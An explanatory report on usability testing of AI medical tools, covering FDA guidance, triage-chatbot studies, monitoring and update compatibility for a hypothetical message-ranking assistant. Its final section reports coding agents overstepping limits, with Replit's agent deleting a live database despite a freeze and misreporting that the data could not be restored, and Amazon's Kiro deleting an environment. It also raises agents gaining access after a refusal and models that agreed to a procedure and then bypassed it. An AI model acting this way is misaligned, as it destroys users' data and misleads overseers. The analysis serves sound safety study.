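The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, and some clinicians valued it. Michigan Public (2026) describes one who credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

But clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. These figures are not directly comparable with the share left in red, but they suggest that redesigning the alerts was not enough by itself.

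### One cycle, from error to retest

Penda's table of problems includes the changes but not whether they worked, which a complete record would also include. In a hypothetical first round of testing, the clinics give six nurses a prototype with 20 messages and 40 minutes, enough time to read them all. One message, which the assistant labels "routine", is from the patient who asks about his stitches and mentions in the fourth line that he is shivering.

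1. **Observed error:** four of the six nurses say they have finished without opening the message.
2. **Root cause:** in interviews, three say they thought "routine" meant that someone had already checked it. The fourth took the one-line reason, "question about stitches", for a summary.
3. **Design change:** the supplier replaces "routine" with "not yet read", removes the reason and shows the whole message.
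4. **Retest:** six other nurses try the new version with a different patient, whose worrying symptom is also in the fourth line. One leaves the message unopened. Another opens it but stops reading after the second line.

The clinics use new nurses and a new message because the first six would now be looking for someone who is shivering.

The drop from four errors to one is encouraging but could be luck. If the new design made no difference and five of these twelve nurses would have left the message unopened anyway, chance would have put at least four of those five in the first group about 12% of the time. The record should therefore list the change as "improved, not confirmed". The nurse who stopped reading made a different error, which gets its own entry and starts another cycle. Perhaps the next version should highlight symptoms, although nurses might then read only the highlighted words.

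### Can simulated users take part?

Nurses simulated by a language model don't get confused in the same places as real nurses, which makes them a weak substitute in formative evaluation. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to real ones in the British chatbot experiment. A supplier may still be tempted to use simulated nurses, because finding six real nurses for an hour, twice, is difficult for a busy team, and a language model can play a nurse at any time for almost nothing.

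In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), language models navigated apps well but did not reproduce the difficulties people had. One likely reason is that a model can have every earlier screen and action in its input, while a person has to remember them. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) warns that when a label clearly matches the task, a model is better at predicting what the designer intended than what users do. A simulated nurse instructed to read every message might do so, and the clinics would never learn that the word "routine" is misleading.

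Simulated users also tend to be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. Models acting as judges often gave more favourable ratings than people did.

Simulated users are still useful for fast, repeatable comparisons. Each time the supplier edits the assistant's instructions, the supplier could run the same 1,000 invented messages, with misspellings and missing details, and see which labels change. The clinics could use simulated patients to find messages that crash the software or come back unranked, so that nurses don't spend their hour on faults that simulation could have found. But a thousand runs of one model do not count as a thousand users in the discovery formula,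 because the runs are not independent. And if the model never makes a particular human error, p for that error is zero.

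## Summative evaluation: testing whether the finished system is safe to use

Once the clinics and their supplier stop changing the message-ranking assistant, they need to test whether people can use the finished version safely. The IEC requires this final test but doesn't specify how many participants it needs. Most of the practical detail comes from the FDA's 2016 guidance.

### What the final test has to include

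| Condition | What the FDA asks for | A way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 15 from each distinct group of users, and no employees of the maker | Testing only nurses when patients use the product too |
| Interface | The final screens, labels and instructions | Rewording a warning after the test |
| Tasks | Every critical task | Leaving out an emergency because it is rare |
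| Training | The training real users will get, then a gap of an hour or longer | Testing people straight after the lesson |
| Setting | Any condition that could affect use, such as dim light, several alarms or interruptions | Using a quiet meeting room |
| Help | Only the help people would have in real use | A moderator who drops hints |

The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. Participants can look at the manual, but nobody tells them to. If real users could phone a help line, the test can include one, as long as the person answering is in another room and doesn't guide participants through the tasks.

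Before the test, the maker writes down what counts as success on each task. Speed is a criterion only where it matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. Some critical tasks depend on what a person knows, which an observer can't see, so the maker asks participants open questions afterwards. For an AI system, one such question is which patients the system was designed for.

Some products need to be tested in real use. A home dialysis machine that works well in a conference room, for example, may work badly in a bedroom. Makers can collect this evidence during a clinical study, but the FDA warns that study participants usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

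### Why makers look for causes instead of a pass rate

If 14 out of 15 nurses complete a task (93%) but the other fails because she can't read the screen, thousands of later users may have the same trouble. The FDA therefore sets no numerical threshold for passing. The maker has to interview participants about each error and trace it to a cause.

In one of the agency's invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Two others do the task correctly but say the same screen confused them, a problem that a pass rate would not show. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the retest.

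In another example, several people skip disinfecting a finger before a blood glucose test although they have read the warning, explaining, "That's just not how I do it." The agency considers the remaining risk acceptable because another change to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. Even a single error is unacceptable, however, if its cause can be fixed.

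A maker can also set an error aside as a "test artifact" if the test itself caused it. For example, a participant might not check an expiry date because she assumes that researchers wouldn't hand out expired parts. Makers can use this label as an excuse, and the FDA warns that many such explanations may mean the test was too unlike real use and needs repeating. The agency also rejects promises to fix a dangerous flaw in the next version. It accepts extra training or a rewritten manual as a remedy only with data showing that the change works.

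With AI products, the cause of a use error will often be the model. In one of the agency's examples, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false ones, and the first remedy it lists is to reduce the false alarms. If nurses ignore the assistant's urgent labels for the same reason, the supplier has to change the model or its threshold, because a brighter label would not help.

### What fifteen users can show

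By the formula used for formative tests, 15 independent users all avoid an error that affects a share p of users with probability (1 − p)^15. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a test without errors, set this probability to 5%:

- (1 − p)^15 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%

This is the 95% confidence limit mentioned earlier. A single error among the 15 raises the limit to 28%. Ruling out low rates takes far more people:

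| Users tested, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

By the higher of the two earlier estimates, the assistant ranks about 131 urgent weekday messages too low each year. Nurses would miss about 24 patients a year if they overlooked 18% of these messages, but only about one if they overlooked 1%.

The clinics might give 15 nurses 20 messages each to save money, but the resulting 300 readings wouldn't be independent. Suppose one nurse in ten always stops after the second line of a message and the rest never do. There is a 21% chance that a group of 15 includes no such nurse, and the clinics would then see 300 correct readings even though the true error rate is 10%.

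Defenders of the small test reply that it was never meant to measure a rate. The FDA calls it "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", meant to find the part of the interface that causes trouble. As evidence, the agency cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, who watched 60 people use one piece of software and analysed smaller samples of them. With samples of 15, Faulkner found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. With samples of five, the average was 86%, but one sample revealed only 55%.

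These figures cover only "known" problems, meaning those that turned up in the study. A problem that affects 1% of users would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once among 60 people. The agency says that a correct sample size would be extremely difficult to calculate, and calls 15 a practical minimum.

The defence is convincing for design flaws that affect many people, since a team can fix a flaw without knowing exactly how common it is. It is weaker when the maker claims that the product is safe. The agency's 2016 outline for a usability report opened with the conclusion that the device is safe and effective. Fifteen sessions without errors support only the narrower claim that the maker found no common flaw under the conditions it tested. The maker needs other evidence to rule out a potentially fatal error that occurs at a rate of 1%.

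### A protocol for the message-ranking assistant

Nurses and patients do different tasks, so the clinics need 15 of each. The twelve nurses who helped with the formative tests now know what to look for, so the clinics recruit other nurses from neighbouring practices. The supplier freezes the model, its instructions and the screens until the last session ends, because a change halfway through would mean testing two products.

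The nurses get the same short training as everyone else, at least a day earlier. Each works two two-hour shifts, on different days. Half start with the weekday shift and half with the Saturday shift.

The clinics plant mistakes in the queue because the assistant would make too few by itself to test anyone. If 2% of messages are urgent and the assistant ranks 5% of those too low, only about one in eight sessions with a 130-message queue would include such an error.

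| | Busy weekday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 4 to 6 p.m., with one of three nurses off sick | One nurse on call |
| Queue | 130 messages, with time to read about 60 | 500 messages, of which her instructions are to open 59 |
| Labelled "urgent" | Nine, of which three are urgent | 34, of which nine are urgent |
| Planted errors | A wound infection, with shivering in the fourth line; sudden weakness in one arm; a baby with a fever, on the mother's account | Chest pain, ranked as routine |
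| Interruptions | Two phone calls and a question from a receptionist | A phone call from a worried relative |
| Success | The nurse opens all three planted messages by six and arranges care | Someone contacts the patient that day |

The 130 messages are the 60 a nurse can read in two hours plus 70, her half of the 140 that two nurses leave unread. Some messages date from the morning, to trigger the rule that moves unopened messages up after four hours. The clinics place the planted errors among the first 60 messages because they already know that a nurse who works down from the top won't reach the later ones.

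As in the earlier weekend example, a nurse who follows her instructions will leave the chest pain message until Monday and so fail the Saturday test. If the protocol counted following instructions as success, all 15 nurses could pass. The clinics should notice the problem while writing the protocol and change the service before paying for the test. The nurse could skim the 441 messages in the lower queue, which would take about 74 minutes at ten seconds each. Or the message form could warn patients at weekends that a nurse might not read their message until Monday, and give them a number to call.

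The team would then need to test that warning with the patients. Each patient gets a situation to write about. The team shows them the symptoms, using a thermometer at 39°C and a photograph of a wound, because people given a written list would copy it. Afterwards, an interviewer asks what they would do if nobody had replied by evening.

The interviews with nurses determine what happens next. Suppose the finished version highlights symptoms, and five of the 15 nurses miss the wound infection. Two say they read only the highlighted words, which didn't include "shivering", so the supplier has to change the highlighting and test it again. Two others ran out of time. The supplier can't fix that, but the clinics can by finding cover for the absent nurse. The last one assumed that nobody would hide a real emergency in a test. The clinics can set her error aside as an artifact of the test, unless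 several others thought the same.

### Testing the user and the AI together

This protocol can show the mistakes nurses make with the assistant, but not whether they do better with it than without it. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers both questions. It distinguishes a device's standalone performance, or whether its output is correct, from the performance of the "human-device team". A maker assesses the team by testing whether the intended users do at least as well with the new device as they do alone or with another device.

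The right balance depends on how much the device leaves to the user. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. The FDA says both kinds of evidence may be useful for the same device. A maker that collects both on the same cases can check whether doctors improve on the model's answers. Most of the trials of human review described earlier could not show this.

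Performance studies need a different design from usability tests. Fifteen nurses may be enough to find a confusing label, but they will rarely be enough to show that a hospital's patients get help sooner. For performance studies, the FDA wants makers to set the criteria for success in advance, justify the sample size statistically and record which software version processed each patient's case. Makers should also break down the results by relevant subgroups, which can include the user's skill level and the conditions of use. For example, a study could compare night and day wards.

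The draft also affects the usability test. Henry and Forton (2026) explain in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* that makers should test how people interpret an output, even when the device is physically simple to use. With a program that predicts sepsis, for instance, the maker should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the system is, and that they recognise when to question or override it.

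None of this is in force yet, and the agency labels the draft "Not for implementation" on its website. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with a first draft on generative AI.

### When the test differs from real use

Test conditions can differ enough from real use to change the result. Researchers disagree about how much this happened in the ChatGPT Health study mentioned earlier. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's product under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

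*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* describes a test of ChatGPT Health that used 30 pairs of cases. One version in each pair included objective data such as laboratory results, and the other gave only symptoms and history. The system had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The prompt told it to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question. Each case came in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and gender.

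Emergency care was the single correct answer in only four of the 60 cases. Those four covered two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can follow missed insulin.

| Condition | Answers | Under-triaged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 32 | 28 | 88% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Both | 64 | 33 | 51.6% |

The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. With three asthma cases for every case of ketoacidosis, the same behaviour would have given 70%, and with the opposite ratio 34%. Like 300 readings by 15 nurses, 64 answers about two conditions contain less information than the same number of independent observations would.

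In March 2026, a team led from Macquarie University in Australia argued that the exam-style format, not the models' ability, caused such failures. They wrote 17 scenarios of their own and gave them to five models. On the asthma scenario, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two models were right every time in both formats.

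The team then tested six models on the original 60 cases, and part of the argument collapsed:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All cases: acceptable answers | Clear emergencies: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

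This time, free text made the emergency figures worse. Reading the answers helped the researchers explain why. The models typically told the patient to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale has no option for "today", so the two language models that converted the text into letters often chose C, "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer counted as under-triage on these four cases had been scored as C.

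The researchers changed "not" to "not only" in the title of the revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, and withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They also acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they have not shown that the format caused its failures.

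Format also does not explain everything. When the asthma case included only symptoms, most answers in each of the four formats recommended something less urgent than emergency care. The original study held that this patient had to go to the emergency department at once, but a doctor who audited some of the answers did not share that view. If the doctor is right, the answer key is wrong; otherwise, the models have a dangerous weakness.

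OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a publication for British GPs. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that tidy case descriptions make the test easier, because real patients leave things out. The British chatbot experiment supports them on that point. The Macquarie team counters that a chatbot can ask a real patient for whatever is missing.

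That helps only if the chatbot asks for more information. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models a patient's information in stages and scored each model's recommendation at every stage. When the right step was to ask for more information, they did so in only 33.5% of cases, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. This test has its own scoring problem, because another language model had to reduce each reply to one of four actions, and many replies mixed questions with advice. The patient's next message was also the same whatever the model asked.

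The test would be closer to real use if the chatbot could ask questions and receive scripted answers, as the Macquarie team proposes. For a summative test, the clinics would also need a person at the keyboard, who reads the final reply and decides whether to go to hospital.

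## Monitoring the system in use and retesting after changes

The summative test covers one version of the assistant, used for a few hours under conditions the clinics chose. After release, nurses get used to the labels, managers change the rota, and other companies update the software around the assistant. The clinics have to keep checking whether the assumptions in their use specification still hold, and decide which changes require another test.

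*Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is draft advice from national regulators in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) and has no legal force. It suggests that makers log each input and output along with the time, the user's actions, the model version and the conditions of use. Logs are not enough by themselves, so the regulators also mention interviews and surveys. They warn that over-reliance may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use.

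The maker of a medical device is legally responsible for monitoring it, but often depends on the hospital or clinic for the data. It can count overrides from its own logs, for example, but only the clinic knows that a nurse was off sick.

### What to watch, and when to act

IMDRF wants makers to set thresholds in advance that prompt an investigation, but gives no numbers. These are possible values for the message-ranking assistant:

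| What to watch | Assumption it checks | Value that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the assistant cannot rank | The share is 5% | 40 in a day, or 8% at any one clinic over a week |
| Overrides of "urgent" labels | Nurses check the labels, and the model's error rates have not changed | 5 percentage points above or below the starting rate in a month |
| Time until a nurse opens an urgent message | Nurses open every one within 30 minutes | One wait of over an hour, or 5% of waits over 30 minutes in a week |
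| Workarounds | Nurses work down from the top and need two minutes per message | One confirmed case, or 5% of messages closed within ten seconds |
| Unintended users and patients | Nurses handle the messages, and patients are adults writing about themselves | One reply from a receptionist, or one ranked message about a child |
| Staffing | Three nurses have six hours each | Any day with two nurses, or any permanent change to the rota |
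| Connected software | The message form, records system and language model are the versions the clinics tested | Any update |

Some of these values are calculated. If the assistant cannot rank 5% of 500 daily messages, the clinics should expect 25 unranked messages a day, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.9. Chance alone would produce 40 or more on only about one day in 400. Others depend on severity. One ranked message about a baby is enough because the safeguard was supposed to send all such messages straight to a nurse.

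IMDRF also recommends separate figures for each site and each relevant group of patients. If three of the clinics had 2% of their messages unranked and the fourth had 14%, the average would still be 5% and nobody would investigate.

Overrides are harder to interpret. In IMDRF's example, clinicians frequently override a device although its monitoring shows that the model is working as expected, which suggests a problem in how the device fits into their work. A fall in overrides can also be a warning, because the rate would fall if tired nurses stopped checking. But it could fall without any change in the nurses or the model. In the earlier example, the perfect nurse's override rate would drop from 84% to 72% if 2% of messages were urgent instead of 1%, as could happen in a bad flu season. When the rate changes, the doctor who samples the overridden labels should also read some that nurses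 accepted.

Sampling is a poor way to find the most dangerous error, an urgent message ranked low. By the lower estimate, this happens once every four days. With about 450 lower-ranked messages a day, that is one in 1,800, so a doctor who read 50 of them a week would find one about every 36 weeks. The clinics would do better to list, each week, the patients who went to hospital within three days of sending a message, and have a doctor read what those patients wrote.

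### Recalls in the first year

Recalls of earlier AI devices suggest that the clinics should watch most closely at the start. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that entered the market by the same route.

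The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The researchers counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately, so one fault could count several times. Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early recalls.

The study's survival curve, which accounts for these differences in follow-up, shows that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year, followed by about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. First recalls were still more common early on, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the headline figure.

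Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Alternatively, larger companies may sell more units and receive more complaints, making faults in their devices more likely to be found. The study also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and such updates probably fix many AI faults.

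None of this shows how many recalls began with a use-environment mismatch. The manufacturers' explanations fell into categories such as diagnostic errors (109 recalls) and lost or delayed function (44), with no separate category for use errors. Ren and colleagues estimated that incorrect use was associated with 3.3 times the rate of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so there may be no difference. The median time to a recall in their sample was 458 days, so a month of careful monitoring after launch would have ended long before most of those problems surfaced.

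### The FDA's four questions about a change

A maker that finds a problem will usually change the product, and then has to decide whether to test it with users again. The FDA's May 2026 guidance has a flowchart for deciding what usability evidence to submit, which Fiala and Maiorana explained at a public meeting in July:

- A. Is the product a modification of the maker's own authorised device, or a new one with a similar interface? If so, go to B. If not, go to C.
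- B. Has the maker changed the user interface, users, uses, use environment, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1. If so, go to C.
- C. Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, go to D.
- D. Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards, should the FDA see new test data? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3.

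| Category | What the maker submits | One of the FDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary | A lesion detector gets a better algorithm but keeps its interface |
| 2 | The same, plus descriptions of the users, environments, interface and known use problems, and a reason for leaving out test data | An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir, with no change to dosing |
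| 3 | A full report, including the use-related risk analysis and a new validation test | The device that doctors use to program the pump gets a touch screen |

In the Category 3 example, the maker replaces a monochrome screen and physical buttons with a small colour tablet and new icons. The FDA explained in the 2022 draft that the new icons and extra steps affect how doctors calculate a dose, and could cause "negative transfer of experience", in which habits from the old device lead to errors on the new one. An experienced doctor may therefore be at more risk than a beginner.

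The draft had no Question D and put every device that reached that point in Category 3. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that the FDA added the question in response to concerns that too many makers would have to submit test data. Question D leaves much to judgement. Fiala and Maiorana said that the three considerations have no fixed order of importance and that "complex" has no fixed definition, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex. In Lenz's experience, FDA reviewers expect to see usability results anyway, so she advises makers to have them ready.

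### When a better algorithm makes the team worse

The most important example for AI is the lesion detector, which marks suspected growths on live video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Because the maker improved only the algorithm, the answer to question B is no, and the FDA expects no new usability data. But doctors who have used the old version for a year may have learned when to trust it, and the new version may fail in different cases.

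Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a user's knowledge of when to trust an AI as a function m: x → {T, F}, which records whether the user trusts the AI to get each input x right. People build this knowledge through experience, and it is never perfect. Experiments in the full version of the paper showed that an update could make the AI more accurate but the human-AI team perform worse. The researchers also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and proposed penalising a new model for errors that the old one did not make.

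Suppose the old version of the message-ranking assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 messages, 45 of them on badly spelled messages. The nurses have noticed, so they check badly spelled messages carefully and trust the rest. The new version makes 30 errors. Ten are on badly spelled messages that the old version also got wrong, but 20 are on well-spelled questions about medicines that the old version ranked correctly.

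| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on badly spelled messages | 45 | 10 |
| Errors on other messages | 5 | 20 |
| All errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors that get through if nurses correct all those on badly spelled messages and no others | 5 | 20 |

The new version makes 40% fewer errors than the old one, but four times as many errors get past the nurses. One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 930 out of 950, or 98%, so a high score does not rule out more errors getting past the nurses.

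The result depends on how well the nurses knew the old version. If they catch a share c of the errors on badly spelled messages, the number that get through is:

- old version: 45(1 − c) + 5
- new version: 10(1 − c) + 20

The new version is worse only if c is above about 57%. The update would help nurses who had never noticed the pattern and do the most harm to those who had learned it best.

Users may be slow to notice that an update has changed where a system makes errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply telling users about an update could help repair trust after failures. But a nurse who trusts the assistant again still doesn't know which messages to check. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how people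 who see an AI system do well at one task may carry their high expectations over to a quite different one. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments followed doctors through an update to a lesion detector.

### Is the FDA right about the lesion detector?

The main argument in the FDA's defense is that the category determines what a maker submits, not what it tests. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. The FDA recommends that makers keep their usability records in either case, and Lenz thinks its inspectors may now look at them more closely. The US rule for lesion detectors, as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, also requires clinical performance testing and separate tests of the algorithm.

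A standard usability test might not find the problem anyway, because fifteen people who have never used the old version have no habits to unlearn. If every new algorithm needed such a test, makers would release improvements less often, and patients would rely on the worse version for longer.

Doctors may also know little about where a lesion detector fails. They can see its false alarms, but when they and the software both miss a growth, nobody finds out at the time. By the calculation above, people who have not learned a system's weaknesses have less to lose from an update.

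These are good reasons not to require a standard test after every change to an algorithm, but they don't show that the interface is unchanged. In its 2022 draft, the FDA lists a device's "logic of operation" as an example of part of a user interface, and tells makers to consider whether an interface change influences the user's thinking or perception. Even if every icon stays in the same place, a doctor who has learned to ignore the marks on certain folds of the bowel could keep ignoring them in a new version whose marks there are usually right. This is called negative transfer of experience.

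In January 2024, the FDA (2024) cleared a new version of GI Genius, a lesion detector made by Cosmo Artificial Intelligence. According to Innolitics' *GI Genius™ Module 100*, the maker tested the new version only on recordings, not during live procedures. On 150 videos containing 338 polyps, sensitivity rose from 86.5% to 88.07%, and the average rate of false positives per frame fell from 1.96% to 1.79%.

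The gain in sensitivity amounts to about five polyps. The new version may have found five more and missed none that the old one had found, or found 25 more and missed 20. The total is the same either way, but the second kind of update would be much more likely to surprise an experienced doctor. When the FDA (2026) cleared a later version in May 2026, the maker stated that the clinical validation from the original authorisation still applied. That validation came before the 2024 change to the algorithm.

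The FDA could fix much of this without asking for a new study. Makers already run both versions on the same recordings, so they could report how many cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right, and whether those cases share a feature a doctor would recognise. If the cases do share such a feature, the maker should test the update with people who are used to the old version. If the new errors are few and scattered, a short summary is probably enough.

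### Retesting the message-ranking assistant

The FDA's flowchart is for makers, but the clinics can make some of the riskiest changes themselves, without telling any regulator. They could use the same questions and add one about new errors:

| Change | Who makes it | What the clinics do first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model behind the same screen | Supplier | Compare both versions on old messages that a doctor has judged urgent |
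| New highlighting of symptoms | Supplier | Repeat the test with nurses who are used to the old highlighting |
| An update to the records system | Another company | Run test messages on one computer and check the labels, order and delays |
| A weekend service | Clinics | Treat it as a new use environment, with its own risk analysis and test |
| Two nurses instead of three | Manager | Redo the workload calculation |

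Testing a new model on old messages requires enough urgent ones, because a random 1,000 would contain only 10 or 20. If the new version makes no new errors on 299 urgent messages, the rate of such errors is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for 299 users. If it makes new errors, the clinics can tell the nurses which kinds of message to watch, which is more useful than only saying that the software has changed.

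Connected software can change without the clinics deciding to change it. IMDRF lists the case of a device that gets worse because another company has altered the general-purpose model inside it. The clinics' contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before switching to a different language model, and to keep the old one available while the two are compared. The maker of GI Genius tested for this kind of risk in the May 2026 version, which allows non-medical programs to run on the same machine. It checked that a failure in one of those programs could not alter what the detector shows the doctor.

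IMDRF also suggests releasing a product in phases and keeping a way to return to an earlier version. The clinics could try each update at one site for two weeks and compare its figures with those of the other three. Two weeks may be too short to reveal a rare error, but it is long enough to spot a jump in unranked messages or delays. Going back to the old version is also a change. After several months with the new one, nurses may have stopped checking badly spelled messages, and they would need a reminder before the old errors returned.

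## Applying the procedure to general-purpose assistants and AI agents

The four clinics' message-ranking assistant can do little more than reorder a queue. Suppose the supplier now offers a version that also answers patients, books appointments and updates records. This version would be an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using other programs, known as tools. The device makers' procedure assumes that a person operates the device. People use an agent too, but the agent also operates other software, so the clinics have to analyse both how people use it and how it uses that software.

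### The agent as a user

The division of a task into perception, cognition and action applies to an agent with little change. The agent receives text from files, tool results and error messages (perception), interprets it (cognition), and calls another tool (action). The designers of those tools have in effect built a user interface for the agent, consisting of tool descriptions, error messages and permissions.

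Suppose the clinics' booking system times out and returns an empty list. The model treats this as a day without appointments, and the agent books forty patients into a full clinic. The booking system returns the same empty list when it times out as when there are no appointments, much as the planning software in Panama drew the same diagram for correct and incorrect entries. Someone who looked only at the agent's action would miss this and blame the model. A clear error message might prevent the mistake, and a booking system that rejects double bookings would stop it from doing harm.

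The IEC's definition of a user covers only people, so treating an AI agent as a user extends the standard, and it changes how testing works. Asking an agent why it did something is less useful than asking a nurse, because the model generates its explanation afterwards and may not give the real cause. But investigators can restart an agent from the same point hundreds of times, changing one error message or one permission. They can use a thousand runs to measure how often that model makes a particular error, though not as a substitute for testing a thousand nurses. If the model makes no such error in 299 runs, the rate is probably below 1%, but only for that version in that situation.

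### Two incidents with coding agents

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. By his public account, it then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and told him that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked.

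| Stage | Interface and permissions | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Database queries apparently returned nothing | No clear error |
| Interpretation | The freeze existed only as text in the conversation | Treated the empty results as a reason to act despite the freeze |
| Action | The agent could change the live database | Ran a destructive command without asking |
| Report to the user | The restore function was working | Stated wrongly that it would not help |

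The evidence for the perception row is weak because it comes from the agent's own explanation, in which it also wrote that it had "panicked". The action row is better supported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. With that separation, the same command from the same model would have destroyed only test data. The separation would not have made the agent obey the freeze or report correctly on the restore function, and those failures are mainly due to the model.

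The second incident led to an argument about blame. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", because an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

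Amazon has a point about the permissions, which belong to the use environment. But its explanation ends the inquiry with the engineer, as "user error" used to do with nurses. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the model chose deletion over a smaller repair. An operator can estimate the two contributions separately:

harmful actions = tasks × share in which the agent attempts one × share of attempts that the permissions allow

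Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month, and in one task out of 2,000 an agent wrongly tries to delete live data. That makes five attempts a month. If the permissions allow 20% of them, the company loses data about once a month. A better model that made half as many attempts would reduce this to about once every two months, while tighter permissions that allowed only 2% of attempts would reduce it to about once every ten months.

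The formula treats an agent's permissions as fixed, but an agent can expand them itself, for example by finding an administrator's password in a file after being refused access. Operators should therefore check the logs for what agents do after a refusal, as well as counting refusals.

### The Compliance Gap experiment

An experiment can show what would have happened with the same model and different tools, which incidents can't. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave agents a set of files to check, with one tool for reading a single file at a time and another for processing a whole batch. Shin measured compliance as the share of files that an agent read individually, based on the log of tool calls and not on what the agent wrote about its work.

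The main experiment covered six models, 50 files and four ways of wording the request, with ten sessions for each combination. With the default wording, none of the models read any files individually in any of the 60 sessions. In a separate experiment of 120 sessions, Shin took the batch tools away from three of the models. The table adds their results from the main experiment under an explicit ban on batch reading:

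| Model | Default wording | Explicit ban, batch tool available | Batch tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 24% |

Removing a tool moved two of the three models from 0% to 100% without changing their weights. This is good evidence that behaviour depends on the environment, but weaker evidence that the models were disobedient before. In Shin's paper, the default wording is "check these files", which doesn't forbid a batch tool. However, the paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to a procedure in all ten default sessions and then bypassed it. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, a clear ban worked as well as removing the tool and, oddly, so did mentioning a deadline. Perhaps these wordings made the required method clearer than the default did.

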